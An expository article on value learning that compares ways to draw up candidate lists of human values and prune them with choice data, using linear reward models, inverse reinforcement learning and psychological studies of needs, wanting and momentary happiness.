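# Learning which properties human values depend on: drawing up a long list and pruning it with behavioural data

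## What it means to learn which properties people value

Value learning is the attempt to build machines that learn what people care about, instead of receiving a finished goal from their designers. Daniel Dewey proposed it in 2011, according to a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong. His idea was to give a machine a pool of possible goals and use evidence about people to update the probability of each. One way to create that pool is to start with a long list of things that might matter to people, such as pleasure, company, novelty and safety. Researchers measure each of these in many situations, then decide which to keep based on records of people's choices.

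Suppose a program logs how a woman called Ana spends her evenings. Over three months she often eats with friends, watches films alone, and tries a climbing class twice but never goes back. She sometimes accepts a paid late shift and sometimes turns it down. Without being told her reasons, the program has to describe what Ana cares about well enough to suggest an evening she has not yet had.

A *property* is anything about an evening that Ana may care about, such as how much company it offers, how new it is, or how tired it leaves her. A *feature* is a function that takes a situation and returns a number measuring a property. For example, hours spent with friends might be the feature for company. The *candidate set* is the full list of features that researchers write down before they use any data to prune it. *Selection* means using data to decide which candidates stay. *Coverage* is whether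 the candidate set contains a measure of every property that matters. Selection cannot improve coverage because it only removes features, so it cannot add one for sleep if nobody wrote one down. The final result is a *reward function*, a rule that scores situations by how good they are, in this case for Ana.

### The linear reward model

The usual reward function is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

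Here s is a situation, for instance one evening, and φ(s) is the row of numbers that the n features return for it. The row w holds one weight per feature. A weight's size shows how much the feature counts, and its sign shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score. The dot means multiplying each feature's number by its weight and adding up the results, which gives the total score R(s). Dropping a feature from the model is the same as setting its weight to zero.

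Suppose Ana's weights are 1 for each hour of company, 0.5 for doing something new and −1 for each hour of travel. Dinner with friends across town involves three hours of company, half an hour of travel and nothing new, so it scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A new film alone at home scores 0.5.

This simple form is practical because the space of all possible reward functions is extremely large, as *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) notes, and a weighted sum reduces it to a handful of unknown numbers. The form is also more flexible than it looks, since it is linear in the features but the features can be anything. If Ana likes company only when she is rested, a feature for "company on a rested evening" captures that, though it makes the list longer.

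Some limits remain however long the list grows. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a reward added up moment by moment cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each moment already includes the promise. They also object that a single score puts every value on one scale. Their example is a person who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. Such a person may have no preference without being indifferent, but a weighted sum must either rank one option higher or score them equally. This matters a good deal for a choice like emigration, though hardly at all for one between dinner and a film.

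### Learning the weights from what people do

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Ng and Russell set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. The reward function has to explain a whole course of action, because Ana may spend Tuesday on a dull errand to free her Saturday. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng modelled an expert as someone maximising a linear combination of known features. They had in mind tasks like driving, where it may be difficult to write down exactly how the driver trades one aim against another. With a linear reward, the total depends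 only on how much of each feature the behaviour accumulates. An algorithm can therefore try some weights, compute the best behaviour under them, and compare its feature totals with the person's. A persistent difficulty, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and one that scores every situation zero fits any behaviour. As a rule of thumb, they picked the reward function that most sharply separates what the person did from the alternatives.

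Pairwise comparisons are easier to collect. Someone describes two evenings, A and B, and Ana picks one. The standard formula for the probability that she picks A is

P(A over B) = σ(w·(φ(A) − φ(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Ana's dinner scored 2.5 and her film 0.5, a difference of 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that she picks the dinner about 88% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Learning means searching for the weights that make Ana's recorded picks most probable. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give this linear form as one version of a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Chatbot developers use the same model, usually with a neural network in place of the weighted sum, when they train on people's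 judgements of which of two answers is better. Sun and van der Schaar count that training as a kind of IRL, and they note that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one.

The formula uses only the differences between two options, so a feature with the same value in both cancels out. If the two evenings in every pair shown to Ana are equally safe, any weight on safety fits her answers equally well, and more such pairs would not help decide whether to prune safety from the list. The formula also assumes that people err in a particular way, making more mistakes when the options are close in value, and this may be false.

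### The alternatives to a long list

A designer can instead write a short list by hand, and perhaps set the weights by hand too. A few well-chosen features need little data, and anyone can read the result. But the designer may forget some features or get them wrong. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws. Those functions covered only one task, and a list meant to cover someone's evenings, let alone their whole life, leaves more room for mistakes. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, say it is impossible to specify every relevant feature in advance for most real-world tasks. A robot that lacks a relevant feature may misinterpret people's corrections.

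The opposite approach uses no named properties. A neural network takes in raw observations, such as camera images or the positions of a robot's joints, and returns a score, building whatever internal features it needs. A property such as company can affect the score even if nobody thought to list it, provided that the observations carry some trace of it. The drawback is that only many varied demonstrations can rule out wrong interpretations of what a person values. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who guides a robot arm so that a cup of liquid stays clear of a laptop. A single demonstration fits the rule "keep away from the laptop", but it also fits "keep the cup upright" and a general preference for curved paths.

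How much more data the raw approach needs depends on the task. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a network working from raw input needed more training examples than one given ready-made features, but converged towards the same performance. The test favoured the ready-made features about as strongly as a test could, because the true reward had been calculated from them. According to the paper, reducing images to features loses information in real settings. The raw approach is also less readable, because a person can't tell from the network's score for an evening whether the company or the wine was responsible.

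Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a robot arm. They first taught the arm each feature separately, using ten traces that guided it from places where the feature was strong to places where it was weak. They then used one, two or three full demonstrations to combine the same number of features into a reward. A network that saw only the raw state received 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations for the same tasks. It matched the feature-based method on the one-feature task but did worse on the others. When twelve volunteers taught the features in a simulator, however, the features no longer gave a reliable advantage. This comparison was somewhat unfair to the volunteers, because the network still had expert demonstrations from the physical arm. Even so, it suggests that named features save data only when the features are good.

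Pruning a long list is a compromise. It keeps the features named and lowers the risk of omitting one that matters, but it has more weights to estimate than a short list. It therefore needs more data, and there are more chances for a useless feature to match Ana's choices by accident. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) test pruning in simulated control tasks. They generate candidate features from polynomials of the state variables and use demonstrations to select which to keep. The rewards they recovered captured the expert's behaviour. Their candidates are only mathematical terms, though, so a pruned list is readable only if whoever wrote it chose features that people understand. Even a long list can miss something people value because, as Bobu and colleagues observe, any finite set of features excludes part of the space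 of possible rewards, however flexible the function that combines them.

### Three questions about a missing weight

Suppose the fitted reward function puts no weight on company, and Ana's friends find this absurd. Perhaps nobody wrote a feature for company, in which case its influence has probably been credited to another feature, such as restaurant meals. Perhaps the feature exists but counts the people in the room, so a packed train scores higher than dinner with her sister. Or perhaps the feature is fine but the log doesn't contain enough information. If Ana sees friends only on Fridays, company and the end of the working week vary together, and nobody can tell from the log which one she values. Company and Fridays are then *confounded* properties. Her friends may also be wrong about how much she values company.

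We can ask three questions about any property: whether it is on the list, whether its feature measures it correctly, and whether the data show that it matters. These questions need separate answers because each problem has a different fix. More varied data would help with the Friday problem, but it wouldn't fix a feature that counts strangers, and at most it might hint that something is missing from the list.

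Measurement is harder than the train example suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider treating human values as features of a reward function and conclude that doing so risks oversimplifying them. For example, to judge whether an action was *helpful*, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and then whether the action brought it closer, which can't be done just by counting people or measuring time. The objection is weaker if a feature can be any function, including a long computation, and they also suggest that large language models may approximate the meaning of many such concepts. Still, working out how to measure a one-word entry on the list can take a whole research project.

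### What predicts a choice and what a person values

Even with good answers to all three questions, a reward function that predicts Ana's choices may not describe what she values. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that preference, as economists use the word, is an insufficient definition of value. A preference in that sense is a function from the state of a person and the world to a decision, and it leaves out the person's reasons.

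Sotala bases one objection on a test for small children called "Less Is More". The child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the *other* one. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, so a record of their choices would show a preference for fewer treats. Sotala also cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, so an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. He thinks behaviour that people both want and like should count for more than behaviour they only want. A bare preference also doesn't explain how values change.

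His most useful example here is how American law adapted to a new situation, the arrival of aeroplanes. The law had traditionally held that a landowner also owned everything above the land. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A machine that had stored only the old preference, that ownership extends upwards without limit, would have had to treat every flight as trespass. To reach Congress's decision, it would have needed to learn why people wanted to own land, and that flights high overhead took away little of what they valued about it while making a new kind of travel possible.

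A list of properties partly answers this objection. A reward function with features for the undisturbed use of one's land and for ease of travel can score a world with aeroplanes in it. The list doesn't help with the three-year-olds, because their pointing doesn't match what they value, and weights fitted to it would be negative on treats. Sotala proposes defining values as concepts that have become associated with good or bad feelings through past rewards. He gives liking priority over wanting but calls that a preliminary conjecture, and he concedes that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

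The practice he criticised is still common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The heavy reliance on preferences is unsurprising, because the sample consists of papers that cite four well-known works, among them *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The 79% figure is also imprecise, since the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but even if it were somewhat lower, most of the sample would still lack a definition.

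Money is the clearest example of a property that predicts choices without being valued for itself. If Ana tends to take the late shift when it pays well, a feature for money earned would predict her choices and survive almost any pruning. Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which keep their appeal even after the link to the original reward is cut, from instrumental values, which lose it. Money is instrumental for most people, who would stop working for it if shops stopped accepting it. Sotala also holds that a concept can acquire an appeal of its own, which would fit someone who keeps saving long after they have any use for the savings. The field's vocabulary does little to keep the two kinds of value apart, since AI researchers, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain, use "reward" both for what is desirable in itself and for what is merely useful.

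None of this matters for forecasting Ana's shifts next month, but it does once a machine acts on the reward function, because the machine could recommend a well-paid post somewhere with nothing to buy and nobody to see. To guard against that, the list of features needs to include the things money gets her, such as a secure home or a free weekend, as well as money itself. The data also needs to include choices in which money doesn't bring those things, such as whether to work for a bonus paid in vouchers she cannot use. If the weight on money then falls towards zero, money was a proxy for the things it gets her. An ordinary log of evenings will contain few choices of that kind.

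## Drawing up the first list of candidate properties

Someone has to write a list of candidate properties before data on people's choices can prune it. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this task *value identification*, which means finding the values relevant to a particular decision. They separate it from estimating how much each person cares about each value, and say that researchers have barely explored how the choice of list affects those estimates. Several ready-made lists exist, and a language model can write a new one in minutes.

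### Philosophers' lists

Philosophers have long asked which things are good in themselves, rather than for what they lead to. William Frankena's 1973 list is one of the most comprehensive answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. It has 18 entries, or about 40 if the grouped ones are split up. On a person's own state, Frankena listed life and activity, health, pleasure, happiness, and harmony within one's life. His entries on the mind are truth, knowledge, beauty and aesthetic experience, and those on other people are love and friendship, fair distribution, virtue and a good name. He also listed power and achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace and security, and adventure and novelty. The Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, reproduces the list as *William Frankena's list of terminal values*.

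Philosophers usually argue for the entries on their lists. Brad Hooker describes a theory on which five things make a life go better: pleasure, friendship, autonomy, significant achievement and knowledge of important matters. The argument for including more than pleasure is that someone could have plenty of it, get much else that they wanted, and still have a poor life because they lacked the other four. On this theory, the five count even for a person who doesn't want them. We can't test that claim with records of choices, because a person who doesn't want knowledge won't look for it. But a candidate only has to be plausible to go on the first list, and philosophers are good at suggesting ones, such as truth, that a designer thinking about everyday activities would overlook.

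Neither list includes money, which is good only as a means. Both lists also contain only good things. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that one could presumably write a matching list of evils, and a model of someone's choices would need one. Suppose Ana gave up her climbing class because the height frightened her. A feature for pleasure would give the class the same low number as a dull lecture, and the model would have no way to represent her fear.

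### Psychologists' inventories

Psychologists need lists that work as questionnaires. Milton Rokeach's list, from 1973, has 18 goals, such as freedom, and 18 ways of behaving, such as honesty, and people rank each set separately. Researchers now more often use a survey by Shalom Schwartz, which Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) describe in *Values in Words*. People rate 57 items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 to 7. Researchers average these ratings into scores for ten broad values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They also subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores, so that someone who gives everything a 7 doesn't appear to value everything more than other people do.

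Schwartz tested his theory in 20 countries, which makes the ten values less likely to reflect the habits of one culture. But people taking his survey can rate only the values a researcher thought to include. Boyd and colleagues suggest that many people, if simply asked what they value, would say that they try to work hard or to be a good mother. The survey cannot record such specific answers.

A questionnaire score also describes a person, but a feature has to describe a situation. Knowing that Ana rates the importance of security at 6 doesn't tell us how secure a particular night out is. An inventory therefore supplies names for the list, but researchers still have to work out how to measure each property in a situation.

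### Lists built from words

In the *lexical approach*, researchers take candidates from the dictionary, assuming that if something matters to many people, their language will have a word for it. They collect a language's words for values or goals and ask people to rate them. They then use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together from person to person. Each group becomes one entry on a much shorter list. Aavik and Allik applied this approach to Estonian words for values, and Wilkowski and colleagues to words for goals.

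The dictionary gives a long starting list that doesn't depend on one author's theory, but the factor analysis can discard things that a model of choices needs, because it works on differences between people. If nearly everyone gives freedom from severe pain the highest rating, those ratings barely vary, so pain may not show up in any group. The analysis can also merge two properties because the same people tend to care about both. People who like tidiness may also like punctuality, but an evening can be tidy without starting on time. The dictionary list also leaves out properties that take a phrase to describe, such as having company on an evening when you are rested.

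In 2014 Boyd and colleagues asked 767 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write in their own words for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The same people also wrote about everything they had done in the past week and filled in Schwartz's survey. Software looked for words that tended to occur together and found 16 themes in the essays on values, among them faith, empathy, honesty, work and indulgence, and 27 in the essays on behaviour. Of the 27 behaviour themes, 14 were linked to the themes in the values essays and only 6 to Schwartz's ten values.

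Most of these links were weak. Boyd and colleagues counted any link that explained at least 1% of the differences between people. The essays also had an advantage over the survey, because each person's vocabulary shaped both of their essays. In a second study, of status updates by 130,828 Facebook users, the researchers removed the shared words from the behaviour themes, and the value themes still had far more links than the survey did. Some of the 16 themes don't look like values, though. One groups "guide", "principle" and "central", and another includes "decision" and "difficult". All five words, or close variants, appear in the instructions people had just read, so people were probably repeating the wording of the instructions.

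Liscio and colleagues criticise general lists for different reasons, arguing that experts draw them up without involving the people they describe and that the results are too generic to use. They favour a separate list for each context, since someone may value freedom over safety in general but reverse the order during a pandemic. In existing work on context-specific lists, a small group of experts extracts the values from what members of the public have written about an issue. Liscio and colleagues want a representative group of the people affected to take an active part, and they want the list to change over time. They offer this as a proposal and have no experiment showing that such lists do better. A list written for pandemic rules would also be of little use to a machine planning Ana's Saturday.

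### Testing ten needs against satisfying events

In *What Is Satisfying About Satisfying Events?* (2001), Sheldon, Elliot, Kim and Kasser listed ten candidate psychological needs and tested them against people's accounts of their own lives. The ten were autonomy, competence, relatedness (feeling close to other people), self-esteem, security, pleasure-stimulation, physical thriving, self-actualisation or meaning, popularity or influence, and money-luxury.

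Participants described the most satisfying event they could recall from a given period and then rated how prominent each need had been in it. If meeting a need helps make events satisfying, that need should stand out in the ratings. The first of the three studies had 322 participants. Together, the studies used three time frames and samples from the United States and South Korea, and a final test asked about unsatisfying events instead.

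Autonomy, competence and relatedness were consistently among the top four needs, both in how prominent they were in the events and in how closely they correlated with the feelings people reported. Self-esteem was the other strong candidate. Pleasure-stimulation ranked below these four, and money-luxury, popularity, physical thriving and meaning were less important.

All of these data are self-reports. Each participant picked an event, remembered it and rated it, so the ranking shows what people associate with satisfaction when they look back. It doesn't show that they seek relatedness when they decide how to spend an evening. Some participants may also be reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that the money was the best thing about an event.

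The ranking also covers only the ten needs that went into it, and comparing these with the other lists shows some gaps. A dash in the table means that a list has no separate entry for that property.

| Property | Hooker (5 goods) | Frankena (18 entries) | Schwartz (10 values) | Sheldon and colleagues (10 needs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | pleasure | pleasure | hedonism | pleasure-stimulation |
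| Company | friendship | love and friendship | benevolence is nearest | relatedness |
| Novelty | – | adventure and novelty | stimulation | part of pleasure-stimulation |
| Safety | – | peace and security | security | security |
| Knowledge | knowledge | knowledge | – | – |
| Tradition | – | – | tradition | – |
| Being a good person | – | virtue | – | – |
| Money | – | – | – | money-luxury |

Prentice, Jayawickreme and colleagues (2019), in *Morality as a Basic Psychological Need*, repeated the test with one of the missing candidates, the feeling of being a moral person. In their second study, 117 Mechanical Turk workers and 72 students described five recent events and rated from 1 to 5 how far each had satisfied this need and the ten original ones. For the most satisfying event, feeling moral came fourth of the eleven in both samples, with averages of 3.73 and 3.75. Self-esteem came first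 in both, at about 4.0, pleasure came seventh among the workers and sixth among the students, and money came last. The differences between feeling moral and the needs ranked above it were not statistically significant.

The order also depended on which event people described. When they recalled a time when they had acted at their best, feeling moral came top in both samples, which is unsurprising given the question. The result for satisfying events still shows the risk of using an incomplete list, because ranking ten needs can't show that an eleventh would have come fourth.

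### Lists written by language models

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to build a much longer list. They began with about 31,000 short situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts. For each one, GPT-4 listed relevant values, rights and duties and stated whether each counted for or against the action. They then trained a smaller model on the results. For driving at the speed limit, for example, this model lists efficiency as a reason in favour and safety as a reason against.

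The dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, but most are repeats. Its 97,700 values have only about 4,200 distinct wordings. Adding the distinct rights and duties gives a candidate set of roughly 21,600.

Sorensen and colleagues had annotators check a tenth of the data. All three annotators judged the entry good in 91% of cases. They could also add anything that was missing, but did so only 0.35% of the time. That low rate is weak evidence of good coverage, because someone doing small paid tasks has little reason to come up with an eighth consideration after reading seven sensible ones, and reading the seven makes it harder to think of something different. A further 613 annotators from varied backgrounds showed no significant differences between groups in what they agreed with, but they all lived in the United States. The situations also limit coverage, since people trying out a moral-verdict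 machine will mostly type in moral questions, and a choice between two pleasant evenings probably doesn't come up often.

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) collects the values that appear in real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. These conversations cover more of ordinary life, but the values in a chatbot's answers may differ from those of the person asking. Researchers can also extract candidate features from datasets in which people judged one text better than another.

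A language model can also lengthen a list one feature at a time, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. Their robot starts with a single feature, the distance to its goal. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm fits this feature's weight to a person's demonstrations and computes the best path under the resulting reward. If this path differs too much from the person's, a program sends both paths to GPT-4o, along with a description of the task and the current list. GPT-4o proposes one new feature that could explain the difference and writes the code to measure it. The algorithm then refits the weights, and the cycle repeats until the two paths are close enough.

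In one test, a simulated robot arm had to carry a mug to new destinations without passing over a laptop. Peng and colleagues scored its paths from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, and their method averaged 0.90. A reward learned directly from the raw state averaged 0.40, about the same as choosing paths at random. When GPT-4o wrote a whole list of features at once from the task description, the average was 0.53. Peng and colleagues blame the poorer results on the many irrelevant features that these lists tended to contain. This is some evidence that a long list does harm when demonstrations are few, but GPT-4o also wrote the lists without seeing how the robot's path differed from the person's, which may explain part of the difference.

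The method had help that it wouldn't get elsewhere. To decide when to stop, the program compared the two paths using the true features, which nobody has in practice. Each task lacked only one or two features. The instructions for the arm also described the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, which is a strong hint about how to carry it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works only where the language model's assumptions match what the person wants. A model might suggest that Ana left her climbing class because of the height or the price, but it is unlikely to suggest that her former boyfriend climbs there.

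### How fine the properties should be

Together, these sources could easily supply several hundred candidates, many of them overlapping. Someone then has to decide how finely to divide them. Company could be one property or three (time with friends, with family and with strangers). A coarse property can hide effects that cancel out. If Ana gains 1 point from each hour with friends and loses 1 from each hour with strangers, and her log contains equal amounts of both, a single feature for company may get a weight near zero. Selection would then drop it, even though company matters to her a great deal. Sheldon and colleagues' pleasure-stimulation has a similar problem, because we can't tell from its rating whether people wanted pleasure or novelty.

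Finer properties avoid this problem but can quickly lengthen the list. If 30 properties each matter differently on working days and at weekends, the list grows to 60. A possible compromise is a hierarchy in which "company", for example, is divided into "time with friends" and "time with strangers". Researchers can then use the fine entries where there is enough data and the coarse ones elsewhere. Liscio and colleagues mention one such hierarchy, which Wilson and colleagues built from text people had written.

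### Near-synonyms

Two features that measure almost the same thing make the weights in a weighted sum hard to interpret. Suppose the list contains both "time with friends" and "time with people she likes", and the two numbers are nearly identical for every evening in Ana's log. Weights of 1 and 0 then fit her choices about as well as 0.5 and 0.5, or even 3 and −2. The predictions hardly change, but someone reading the weights could draw three different conclusions about what Ana values.

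Sorensen and colleagues remove duplicates by comparing the wording. In their example about cycling to work, "be environmentally responsible" and "contribute to a cleaner environment" have a similarity of 0.94, so their system keeps only one. This is quick and works well for plain repeats, but it is less reliable for short phrases such as "being alone" and "being lonely", which resemble each other even though Ana may enjoy one and dread the other.

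The needs were harder to separate in Prentice and colleagues' first study, where the average correlation between needs was 0.73 among the Mechanical Turk workers (1 would mean that the needs always rose and fell together). The researchers therefore compared feeling moral with one other need at a time. Feeling moral added nothing to predictions of people's well-being once self-esteem was in the model, but it helped alongside every other need. Yet a model that treated feeling moral and self-esteem as separate matched the pattern of ratings better than one that merged them. People seem to distinguish the two, but these data provide no reason for a selection method to keep both.

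One sensible way to decide whether to list two similar properties separately is to look for a situation where a person has one without the other. For example, if Ana admits to a mistake that hurt a friend, she may feel that she did the right thing without feeling good about herself. Since such situations exist, both properties belong on the first list, and researchers need to look for data that include some of these situations. If nobody can think of one, researchers lose nothing by merging the two properties.

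### Goods that are useful only as a means

Frankena's list leaves out money because it covers only things valued for their own sake, but a list used to learn values from people's choices needs to include it. Without a feature for money, we might wrongly attribute Ana's paid late shifts to her valuing achievement or being out of the house.

It is better to include instrumental goods such as money and label them as instrumental, so that nobody later mistakes a large weight on money for a finding about what Ana ultimately wants. Rokeach's term "instrumental values" can cause confusion here, because he used it for ways of behaving, such as honesty, which many people value for their own sake.

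### What a longer list costs

The advice so far has mostly been to add entries, and each one has a price. The simplest way to see it is to suppose that researchers test every candidate separately. They keep a feature if its link with people's choices is so strong that a feature with no real link would pass only 5% of the time. If the list contains 200 features with no real link, the number that survive by luck will be about

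200 × 0.05 = 10.

Suppose the list also contains 10 properties that do matter, and the test detects 8 of them. Then 10 of the 18 properties that pass the test don't matter. Collecting more choices would help the test detect the other two properties that matter, but it wouldn't reduce the number of irrelevant ones that pass, because the 5% false positive rate doesn't depend on the amount of data.

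A stricter threshold reduces the number of false survivors. Dividing 5% by 200 gives a threshold of 0.025%, which lowers the expected number from 10 to 0.05. However, it also makes a property with a real but modest effect more likely to fail. By the usual sample-size formula, keeping an 80% chance of detecting such a property takes about 2.6 times as much data as at the 5% level.

We can check Boyd and colleagues' result with the same arithmetic. Comparing 16 themes with 27 kinds of behaviour gives 432 chances for a false link, against 270 for Schwartz's ten values. With 767 people, a link large enough for them to count would appear by chance in about 0.6% of comparisons. That is two or three false links for the themes and one or two for Schwartz's values. The themes had links with 14 kinds of behaviour, so their longer list explains only a small part of their lead over Schwartz's values.

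Ten is optimistic in one respect, because it applies only to features with no link to people's choices. In Ana's log, Fridays overlap with seeing friends, so a feature for Fridays would pass far more than 5% of the time.

Fitting all the weights at once, as the linear reward model does, accounts for this overlap but needs enough data. Ana's three-month log covers about 90 evenings, so with 200 features, infinitely many sets of weights will usually fit all 90 equally well. Researchers then have to shorten the list, pool many people's records and assume those people resemble Ana, or add another assumption, such as that most weights are zero.

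When a candidate joins the list also matters. A person or language model that looks at Ana's choices and proposes a feature that seems to explain them may in effect have considered and rejected dozens of others. The proposed feature will then tend to fit those same choices well, whether or not it matters to her. If researchers write the list before they open the log, they can at least count the candidates and set the threshold to match. Features added later, such as those GPT-4o proposed to Peng and colleagues' robot, need to be tested on choices that weren't used to suggest them.

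## Turning pleasure, novelty and belonging into measurable quantities

Researchers have to turn each entry on the list into a numerical feature before they can include it in a weighted sum. Pleasure, novelty and belonging are good entries to start with because they appear on many lists and researchers have already proposed formulas or scales for them.

### What a usable definition has to do

A machine that plans Ana's evenings will compare things she has never done, so each feature must return a number for any situation the machine may have to evaluate. A questionnaire that Ana fills in on Sunday can't score a concert next month unless something predicts how she would answer. The number must also match people's judgement in clear cases. For example, any sensible measure of companionship gives dinner with her sister a higher score than a ride on a packed train. Borderline cases matter less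 at this stage because people disagree about them.

It is harder to find a definition that still works once a machine is used to raise the number. Suppose the feature for pleasure counts the minutes of laughter that Ana's phone picks up. In three months of old recordings, laughter may track her enjoyment quite well. But a machine that plans her evenings to raise the count could leave her alone with a sitcom, because the phone also picks up the laugh track. If she never watched sitcoms in those months, the problem won't appear in the recordings. Researchers therefore can't check this requirement on old data alone, and also have to search for situations where the number is high but people object.

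### Wanting and liking

Ana probably enjoys what she keeps choosing, but not always. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the evidence that people can *want* something (be motivated to get it) without *liking* it (getting pleasure from having it), as Sotala also argued. In their theory, the brain chemical dopamine drives wanting but doesn't produce liking. Repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive for months or years, so they want the drug more and more, even if they enjoy it no more than before.

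Babies, apes, monkeys and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking without relying on what an animal seeks out. In one set of experiments, researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains involved in motivation. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet their facial reactions were normal when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike it. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food without showing any more liking for it.

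We can't tell what a rat feels from its face, so results from people matter more here. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons gave a worthless placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

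Some addiction researchers still link low dopamine to reduced pleasure, and Robinson and Berridge are defending a theory they first proposed in 1993. Whoever is right about dopamine, the button result still shows people repeatedly choosing something that gave them no pleasure they could report.

Choices reveal wanting more directly than liking because a choice comes before the experience it leads to. Liking can affect the choice only through what the person remembers or has learned from earlier experiences. Suppose a cocaine user, given one button for cocaine and another for salt water, pressed the cocaine button 70% of the time. The formula for pairwise comparisons would then give cocaine a score about 0.85 higher than salt water, since σ(0.85) is about 0.70. That score would predict the user's next presses well, but it shouldn't be read as a measure of pleasure.

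Most of Ana's choices are nothing like this, and she probably likes an ordinary dinner or film about as much as she wants it. The difference becomes a problem when a machine looks for whatever she will choose most reliably, because it may find things she wants much more than she likes.

### An equation for momentary happiness

Researchers can avoid inferring pleasure from choices by asking people how they feel. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, did this during a gambling task and fitted an equation to the answers. In each of 150 rounds, 26 people in a brain scanner chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three rounds, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The equation is

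Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Here t is the current round, and each sum runs over all the rounds j up to and including it. The terms are:

- w₀ is the person's baseline happiness.
- CR is the certain reward, if the person took it.
- EV is the expected value of the gamble, if the person took that instead. A gamble between £0 and £2 has an expected value of £1.
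- RPE is the reward prediction error, the outcome of the gamble minus its expected value.
- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which makes older rounds count for less.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ say how strongly each kind of event affects this person's happiness.

The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a reward from five rounds ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of a new one. On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. Prediction errors had more weight than expected values, so people's happiness depended largely on whether they did better than expected. Their total earnings made little difference. They started with £20 and ended with an average of £28.51, but their happiness didn't rise.

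The result has held up fairly well. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the task as a phone game with 18,420 unpaid players and found the same pattern of weights. In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) repeated it independently with 50 people, and the equation explained 54% of the variation. But several rival equations did about as well. For a fifth of participants, the best equation used only the money they received and left out expectations.

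In this replication, with happiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and money in euros, the average values were 0.14 for w₁, 0.06 for w₂, 0.15 for w₃ and 0.81 for γ. Suppose someone takes a gamble between €0 and €1 with an expected value of €0.50. Winning raises happiness by 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.105. Losing changes it by 0.06 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.5 = −0.045, even though the person has lost no money. One round later, either effect has shrunk to 81% of its size.

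In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on one of two racing cars. Participants could see how many points they would get if each car won, but had to learn from experience how often it won. They gave these two factors roughly equal weight when choosing. Their happiness depended mainly on whether they had won and how surprising the result was, and the size of the prize made little difference. Prize size would therefore seem to matter a good deal to them if the weights were fitted to their choices, but hardly at all if the weights were fitted to their happiness. However, participants were told to collect as many points as possible, so their choices may partly reflect that instruction.

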